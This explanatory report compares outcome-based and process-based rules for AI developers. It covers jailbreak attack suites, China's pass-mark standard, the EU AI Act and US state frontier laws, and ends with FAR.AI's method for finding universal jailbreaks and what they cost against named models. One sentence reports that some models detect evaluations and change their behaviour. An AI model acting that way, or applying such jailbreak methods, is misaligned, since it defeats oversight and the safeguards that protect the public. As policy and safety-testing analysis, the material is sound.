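# Outcome-based and process-based AI regulation: judging developers by measured attack success or by documented procedures

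## What a regulator can check in an AI developer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject, including some that a government would want them to avoid, such as how to break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Rules against this kind of misuse take two broad forms. An outcome-based rule sets a result that the developer must achieve, such as a limit on how often attackers get dangerous help from a model, and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. A process-based rule requires the developer to take and document certain steps, such as risk assessment, testing and review. Regulators of food, chemicals, cars and offshore oil have used both forms since before AI, and most of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from those industries.

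Suppose a company called Tern wants to release a chatbot in two countries that each require approval first. In one country, the regulator asks for access to the chatbot. Officials send it several thousand requests for dangerous help, many worded to get around its defences, and count how often it complies. If the count is low enough, the regulator approves the release.

Officials in the other country review Tern's documents and don't test the chatbot themselves. They ask for Tern's risk plan, which lists the harms the company foresees and its measures against each. They also ask for dated records of Tern's own tests, notes on what the engineers changed afterwards, and the signatures of the managers who approved the release. Tern gets its approval if the documents are complete and the officials find them credible. These officials learn a good deal about how Tern works, but they have to trust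 the company's account of how the chatbot behaves. The officials who test the chatbot see how it behaves during the test but learn almost nothing about the company.

### How a test of safeguards works

Both regulators are interested in Tern's safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitors that should stop a model from giving dangerous help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Filters screen users' messages and the model's replies. Some monitors read the model's reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should block.

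To test safeguards, a regulator needs an attack suite, a defined set of attacks and harmful requests to run against the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a test. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests. Each jailbreak turns a plain request into a new prompt or changes the settings under which the model runs. The tester records the model's response, and a judge reads it alongside the original request and decides whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person or a program, such as another language model. The attack success rate is the share of cases the judge counts as successes.

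The regulator can calculate that share in more than one way. Say it tries 10 jailbreaks on each of 400 harmful requests, for 4,000 attempts, and the judge counts 80 successes. Tern's attack success rate is 2% of attempts. But if those 80 successes fall on 60 different requests, the jailbreaks worked on 15% of the requests. If the pass mark (the highest rate the rule allows) is 5%, Tern passes by the first measure and fails by the second.

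An attack suite can estimate the cost of breaking a model instead of reporting a simple percentage. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber security, and estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. The estimate was less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for Grok 4.5, and $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone.

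The 2025 jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, measures how often a system responds acceptably to hazardous requests, first without a jailbreak and then under attack, using the same evaluators. It reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". A system that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points. A system that behaves badly from the start could have a gap close to zero, so a regulator would need the baseline as well as the gap.

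### Four kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and specify the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules apply to the firm's output, and specify a level it must reach by whatever means it chooses. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, and require the firm to study its own risks and write its own plan for controlling them.

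Meat processing is their clearest example of management-based regulation. US inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method the trade called "poke and sniff", which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, pick the points where they could control them, set their own limit for each point and keep records. Inspectors may review a firm's plan and records and take their own samples, so even this process-based regime allows direct checks on the product.

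Management-based rules differ in how much they require of firms. US workplace safety rules for hazardous chemicals, which followed the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, require firms to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit compliance every three years. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but not to follow it.

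*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 US National Academies report on high-hazard industries, later classified rules more finely, along two axes. The first is whether a rule commands an action (means) or a result (ends). The second is whether it targets one contributor to a problem (micro) or directs the firm's attention to the whole problem (macro). A standard for car headlights, for example, is micro because it targets one factor in road deaths. The last column below applies this classification to Tern.

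| Type of rule | Common labels | The committee's example | The same type applied to Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive regulation, design standards | Install a particular type of valve | Install a filter of a specified kind |
| Micro-ends | Performance-based regulation | Limit sulfur dioxide emissions to certain levels | Keep the attack success rate below 5% |
| Macro-means | Management-based regulation, performance-based regulation | Engage in threat and risk analysis | Write and follow a risk plan |
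| Macro-ends | Liability, general duties, outcome-based regulation | Avoid a transportation accident | Pay damages if the chatbot's help leads to harm |

The committee itself complains that the labels are confusing. "Performance-based" appears in two cells because some professionals use it for management rules. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) also points out this mislabelling. "Outcome-based" sits with liability in the bottom row. A pass mark on an attack suite is outcome-based in the ordinary sense, because it fixes a result and leaves the means open, but on the committee's grid it belongs under micro-ends, with a shock-resistance test for an electrical component.

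The grid is most useful for separating two duties that people often lump together as "checklist compliance". Under a checklist rule, the regulator decides what Tern must show, such as an input filter, a named safety officer and a test report dated before the release. An official can confirm each item without knowing much about language models. Under a management-based rule, Tern writes its own plan. Coglianese and Crum favour this approach in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) because AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They would have the plan document the system's current uses, its goals, and its possible failures and harms. The firm would then repeat a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) found much the same cycle in all four regimes they studied: UK rules for online platforms,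 UK rules for financial services, data protection law, and the EU's AI Act. Under each, firms are expected to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure and improve the safeguards.

Reviewing such a plan is harder than ticking off a list, because a plan can be complete and still be poor. The National Academies committee warns that agencies may lack the expertise to review plans tailored to individual firms, and that smaller firms may have to hire people to write theirs.

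Coglianese and Crum make a different main distinction. They group both micro types together as "guardrails", so a checklist and a pass mark belong to the same category. The grouping makes sense from a regulator's perspective, because both kinds of rule require the government to know in advance what to demand, whether a particular filter or a particular score.

A duty to test is different from a duty to pass, though the two are easy to confuse. If the law tells Tern to run an attack suite before release and file the result, Tern complies by doing so, even if the attack success rate is 40%. That rule is process-based, even though it produces a number. It becomes outcome-based once a high attack success rate keeps the chatbot off the market. One regime can contain both duties. According to a later chapter of the National Academies report, regulators who require management systems tend to combine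 them with micro-level rules for specific sources of risk.

### From test scores to harm

An attack success rate does not measure the harms a government ultimately wants to reduce, such as poisonings and break-ins. Performance standards commonly use indirect measures like this. Coglianese and Lazer allow for them in their definition, which covers the social outputs of a firm's activity "or proxies for them". In slides on the four-part grid, Coglianese describes performance-based rules as mandating outputs at points on a causal pathway to the ultimate problem. A chatbot's response to a hostile prompt is one such point, some way before the actual harm.

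Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the true criterion of success, which might be an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the developer's policy. Testers rarely have that ruling for every response, so they use the judge, which is often a poor substitute. A precise criterion can also be meaningless. In the paper's example, a tester could define a dangerous response as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but would learn nothing about safety.

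The suite also covers only the attacks someone put into it. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls its test a floor and denies that a model with no universal jailbreak is certified secure. Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review.

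Even a perfect measurement of the chatbot would leave out outside factors that affect how much harm it does. CSET notes that how much a language model helps someone break into a network depends on the attacker's existing skill, how the attacker uses the model and the network under attack. Other developers matter too. An attacker whom Tern's chatbot refuses can try a competitor's, so Tern could reach an attack success rate of zero while the number of attacks in the world stayed the same. The rate can also overstate the harm. A chatbot that fails against every jailbreak but contains little information about chemistry may do less damage than a well-defended one that contains a lot and fails once.

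Tern's documents are less direct evidence about harm than its score on the attack suite. They can show that engineers installed a filter, but not whether the filter works, which the attack suite is meant to measure. The National Academies committee makes the same comparison for rules in general. It says that rules prescribing specific actions are further removed from the concern that motivated them than rules setting a performance level, though compliance with performance rules can be costly or difficult to verify.

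### Liability after the fact

Liability is the kind of outcome rule that is based on harm itself. The government approves nothing in advance, but if someone is injured and a court holds Tern responsible, Tern pays damages. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue that liability should be the key mechanism for regulating AI, carefully divided between the companies that develop it and those that deploy it. They criticise the EU's AI Act for trying to prevent harms in advance through a system modelled on product safety.

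The threat of a lawsuit can lead people to take precautions. In the National Academies' example, a cleaner puts out a wet-floor sign without an official ordering it. CSET reports that one argument for making AI companies liable is that a developer that expects to pay for harm should test its models more thoroughly.

The incentive works only on a firm that expects to pay. The committee lists several reasons why a firm might not. Its managers may believe that no accident will happen, or know that bankruptcy or insurance would limit the bill. If Tern is small, it could not pay for a mass poisoning. AI also adds problems of proof. CSET points out that harm from a model's output is hard to quantify, and Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows a model's weaknesses, another company adapts it, and only the final user knows what it is for. Legal responsibility usually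 depends on what a party could foresee, and each of these parties has only part of the relevant information. Liability is still useful in ordinary cases. The objections are strongest for the harms covered by attack suites for chemical and biological misuse, because the committee also warns that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where harm can be catastrophic.

Before release, then, a regulator can check a developer's measured attack success rate, its documented procedures or some combination. The choice depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether anyone can fairly compare Tern's attack success rate with a rival's. The second is how a developer might satisfy either kind of rule without making its chatbot any safer. The third is how soon an attack suite or a required procedure goes out of date as attackers and models change. The fourth is what testing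 and documentation cost, and whether a company of Tern's size can afford them as easily as the largest developers can.

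## What AI rules now require developers to measure or document

As of December 2026, most AI rules require developers to plan for risks, run tests and keep records, but few set a score that a model must reach. The clearest exception is a Chinese national standard with pass marks for a chatbot's answers and refusals. Tern could work out from the standard exactly how many unacceptable answers its chatbot may give, but not how often a jailbreak may succeed.

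### China's pass marks for answers and refusals

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which all build AI models, helped draft it. CSET translated it into English in May 2026.

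The main rule requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to contain none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 range from defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets to medical or financial answers that contradict common scientific knowledge. The list does not explicitly mention chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks, so a tester who wanted to cover them would have to use a broader heading, such as endangering national security.

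An appendix explains how to run the test, which requires three banks of questions covering every language and medium the service offers. The tester must update the banks at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 50 questions for each of the 17 "core values" and discrimination risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for human judges and 1,000 for software | 90% of answers acceptable in both checks |
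| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of a list of topics | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Suppose Tern offers its chatbot in China and the tester draws the smallest samples allowed. People judge 1,000 answers, of which up to 100 can be unacceptable. Software, such as a keyword filter or a text classifier, checks the answers to another 1,000 randomly drawn questions, with the same limit. The chatbot may answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and may refuse up to 15 of the 300 harmless ones.

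The limit on over-refusal (refusing harmless questions) matters because a chatbot that refused almost everything would do very well on the other two tests. The harmless questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics, so Tern can't avoid politically risky answers by having its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 50 on terrorism and extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. Tern's chatbot could give unacceptable answers to all of these and still score about 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. A government mainly worried about one severe kind of harm would need a separate pass mark for it.

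### Who runs the Chinese test, and whether it includes attacks

The standard applies to companies that provide AI services and also serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so any of the three could run the test. It sets the required size and coverage of each question bank but includes no official questions, so a provider testing itself can write its own. The standard grew out of an earlier technical document, translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which was also meant for providers assessing themselves.

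The 90% pass mark is a requirement in the main text, while the 95% and 5% pass marks for refusals are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The State Administration for Market Regulation classifies the whole document as a "recommended" national standard, and the document contains no fines.

The standard matters in practice because of the approval system around it. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, require a safety assessment and a filing with the authorities from any provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. The standard is aimed mainly at those services, and its introduction lists filing, registration, testing and evaluation among its uses. A poor score could therefore delay Tern's filing, although the standard doesn't bar a failing service from the market. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can order a provider to correct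 violations and, in serious cases, to suspend its service. In a note to its translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

Testers could add jailbreaks to the question banks, but the appendix does not require them. Under the main text, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal content. Many jailbreaks work by hiding that purpose, so a chatbot could refuse 95% of the obvious questions and still answer disguised ones.

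The standard deals with attacks in a separate clause, which requires providers to monitor what users type for malicious inputs, including adversarial attacks. An assessor checks the provider's documents for a monitoring system, a method of detecting attacks, and logs, but nobody has to attack the model and measure how often the attacks succeed. China's rule is therefore process-based for resistance to attack, although it is outcome-based for a model's answers to plain questions. The reason may be that the drafters were concerned mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse. The translators read them that way, so they mostly chose "safety" for a Chinese word in the title that can also mean "security".

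The standard also sets numerical limits for training data. A provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software. For much of the remaining assessment, assessors read documents, including contracts with data suppliers, training records for data labelers, and records of the safety assessments required after every important update. A provider fails a part of the assessment if any result in it is missing, apart from results for a few optional items.

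### The EU requires tests but sets no common score

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. Parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which include large language models. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices.

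Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before putting it on the market. The provider chooses these itself, but it must define them before testing and they must suit the system's purpose.

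Article 15 is closer to an outcome-based rule. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The Act does not define "appropriate" numerically. Official European technical standards can supply the detail, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

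For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, providers check their own compliance before sale, and national authorities supervise them afterwards. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

No developer has to meet Articles 9 and 15 yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, also gives the December 2027 date.

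Tern's chatbot would not be a high-risk system merely because it could answer dangerous questions. If another company turned it into a hiring tool, that company would take on a provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

Article 55, which already applies, is more relevant to a general chatbot. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

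Article 55 would require Tern to test its model and reduce the risks that the tests revealed, but the Act sets no attack success rate that the model must meet or at which Tern could stop reducing those risks.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to write a framework for managing severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They must define levels of risk and decide in advance which levels they will accept. Before releasing a model, they must evaluate it, in many cases with independent outside evaluators, and send a report justifying the release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Their safeguards must be robust to attacks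 such as jailbreaking.

A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must not release the model, so under the Code a test result can keep a model off the market. But each developer writes its own criteria, so two companies could get the same score on the same attack suite and reach opposite decisions while both complying with the Code.

The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mills. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the Office's enforcement role. The Office can demand documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the Western authorities discussed here, the Office has the clearest power to test a developer's safeguards directly,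 but the law sets no score to compare the results with.

### California enforces the developer's own plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first US state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most powerful models. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

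A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators to judge whether those safeguards work.

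With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

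The numbers in SB 53 determine which companies and harms it covers, when reports are due and how large a penalty can be, but none of them limits how often attacks may succeed. However, a large developer must by law comply with its own framework, so any limit it sets there is binding. If Tern promised in its framework to get the attack success rate below 5% before any release, releasing a model at 12% would be a violation, but the same release might be lawful if Tern had promised only "rigorous testing". Tern would therefore have good reason to leave a specific number out of its framework.

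SB 53 doesn't require the state to test any model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, though smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information and report incidents. The Attorney General would probably learn that Tern had ignored its framework only through an incident, a revealing document or an employee who came forward. The law forbids retaliation against staff who report violations if their job is to handle critical safety risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

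Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify the removals and keep the full version for five years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group whose principles the legislature endorsed, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 requires developers to disclose a good deal but leaves most of the verification to whistleblowers and evaluators the developers choose.

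### New York and Illinois add officials and auditors

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires the framework to cover the same ten subjects. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

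New York's version is stricter in several respects. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the Attorney General enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

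New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and people to contact, but contains no test results. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

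The office can write further rules and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks directly. It could probably use this power to collect more test results, but the act contains no score that a model must reach.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. It was the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins reports that the audit requirement starts a year later. The audits address a weakness in California's approach by having someone other than the developer routinely check whether it follows its framework, though a developer could still pass by following a weak one.

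### Federal law and voluntary standards

The US federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models (Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models*). The White House has urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. Two drafts would do so, but neither is law (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In December 2026, Smith expected the differing state rules to remain in place after the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could set a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). SB 53 contains a clause under which it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

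The states are moving in the same direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) goes further and calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework", which would consist of management-based rules.

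Developers can also follow voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates and documents its system's security and resilience, among other qualities. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. NIST does not check whether companies follow the framework, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

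ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is more formal. A company seeking certification must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat its risks, study the effects of its systems on people, and conduct internal audits and management reviews. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls the standard lists. An outside certification body audits the company and can withdraw the certificate if the company fails to meet the standard. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it would not show Tern's attack success rate.

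These voluntary standards can become binding under state law. California and New York both require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. Tern would not have to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but if it committed to the standard in its framework, it would have to keep that commitment.

The table below sorts the rules by what a regulator, auditor or company checks under each.

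| What they check | Rule | Score the model must reach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers and refusals, plus documents on attack detection | GB/T 45654-2025 | 90% acceptable answers; 95% refusal of harmful questions; no more than 5% refusal of harmless ones | None in the standard; suspension of service under the Interim Measures |
| Risk management and test results | EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (from December 2027) | Thresholds set by the provider; an "appropriate level" of robustness | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
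| Evaluations, adversarial testing and risk reduction | EU AI Act, Article 55 | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| The developer's own risk criteria and its case for release | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Criteria set by the developer | None for declining to sign; Article 55 still applies |
| A published framework, compliance with it, and incident reports | SB 53 | None, unless the developer's framework sets one | $1 million per violation |
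| The same, plus a disclosure statement | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None, unless the developer's framework sets one | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| The company's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Loss of the certificate |
| Whatever the organisation chooses to review | NIST framework | None | None |

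## The case for judging developers by measured attack success

Most AI rules let each developer decide how well its safeguards must work. Supporters of outcome-based rules object that a company can work hard on safeguards and still release a model that is easy to misuse. If its engineers spend a year building filters and an amateur gets past them in an afternoon, the filters offer little protection, however carefully the company documented its work. These supporters think a regulator should attack every developer's finished model in the same way and count how many attacks succeed.

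The most detailed evidence comes from FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, a July 2026 comparison of four leading models. FAR.AI argues for common, public measurement of safeguards, which any outcome-based rule would need.

### Why effort is a poor guide

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had broken every model they tried, though some took much longer than others. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, and Davies attributed the gains to investment in engineering. So effort helps, but a regulator can't tell how much from the size of a company or the quality of its model.

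Developers' publications are not much better. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Tern could truthfully announce that its new chatbot resists twice as many attacks as the old one, even if it were still the easiest chatbot on the market to break.

Developers also disagree about which weaknesses are serious. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave described how developers respond to reports of severe universal jailbreaks. One replies that the problem is "not on our roadmap", while another treats the same kind of output as a top priority. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, add that developers assess such reports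 internally and have an incentive to play them down. FAR.AI tests models before release and stands to gain from more testing, but any company that grades its own weaknesses does have a reason to be lenient.

A common test would remove that discretion, but there is no agreement yet on which test to use. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the Resilience Gap as the first industry-standard measure of its kind, and FAR.AI describes its own standard as the first shared bar for frontier models. A regulator would have to choose between them or write another.

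Supporters also like outcome-based rules because they let engineers choose their methods. Specialists still disagree about the best defences against jailbreaks. Gleave would start with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Monitors that read the model's internal signals are cheaper to run, but Gleave warns that several defences built on the same signals may all fail together. A checklist rule that required one of these designs could commit every developer to the wrong one. Under an outcome-based rule, Tern could use either design, or a new one, as long as the attacks failed.

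### The weakest available model

An attacker needs only one model that will help. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, attract attention or find one they can break. Suppose three leading models would each cost $14,000 to break and a fourth would cost $58. An attacker who can choose among them needs to spend only $58. Strengthening the top three would not change that price, but bringing the fourth up to their level would raise it more than 200-fold.

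This is an argument for setting a common minimum instead of letting each developer choose its own target. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies write their own risk criteria, so attackers could end up using the model of the company with the loosest criteria.

For the same reason, a pass mark is less effective if it covers only some models. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the leaderboard, but in *Security Stress Test* (2026) it reported that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

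### How FAR.AI tested four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories and online forums, added a few of their own, and reduced them to 67 components. Combining these gives more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

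The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and outside specialists reviewed them. In the other half, the harmful purpose is explicit. Models refuse almost all of these without a jailbreak, but Gleave said that a working jailbreak gets them answered almost as easily as the technical requests.

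Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team screened the attacks in three stages. The team ran each stage on one model and one domain at a time.

1. The team tries each attack on eight requests from the domain, and keeps it if it works on at least four.
2. It tries the surviving attacks on 24 different requests, and keeps those that work on at least half.
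3. It runs the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that works on at least 75% of them, or 54, counts as a universal jailbreak.

This shortcut should miss few universal jailbreaks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. The automated judge causes more undercounting, since it missed about a quarter of the successes that human reviewers found.

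The four models were Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. In the first stage, Claude and GPT ran at a medium reasoning setting and the others at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference did not favour Claude and GPT, which did best.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
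|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of the first one: chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
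| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. However, the expert's attacks mostly did better in the same domains as the random ones. A regulator without a skilled red-teamer could therefore still identify the domains where these two models were weak, but it would badly underestimate how weak they were.

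Biology was the only domain in which all four models withstood the attacks. According to Gleave, developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to get right. The line between harmless and dangerous requests is also clearer in biology than in chemistry. The result suggests that the developers of Grok and Gemini could have protected the other domains better but had not yet done so, a gap that a common test can expose. It is also some evidence for process-based rules, because the commitments seem to have worked where they applied.

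A newer model isn't necessarily safer, as Grok shows. Among the expert's attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. Its developer could have described the improvement in biology accurately and still given buyers the wrong impression of the model. The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either.

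### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI calculates its headline prices by dividing what it spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 at about $58 each, which implies a total of roughly $3,700. But a real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They multiply the price of an attempt by the number of attempts spent on each attack and the number of attacks someone must try before finding one that works.

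They assume an attacker who saves effort by first trying each attack on eight requests, dropping it if it works on fewer than half, and confirming the remaining attacks on about 100. They also raise the estimate if the successful attacks are near-copies, because a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

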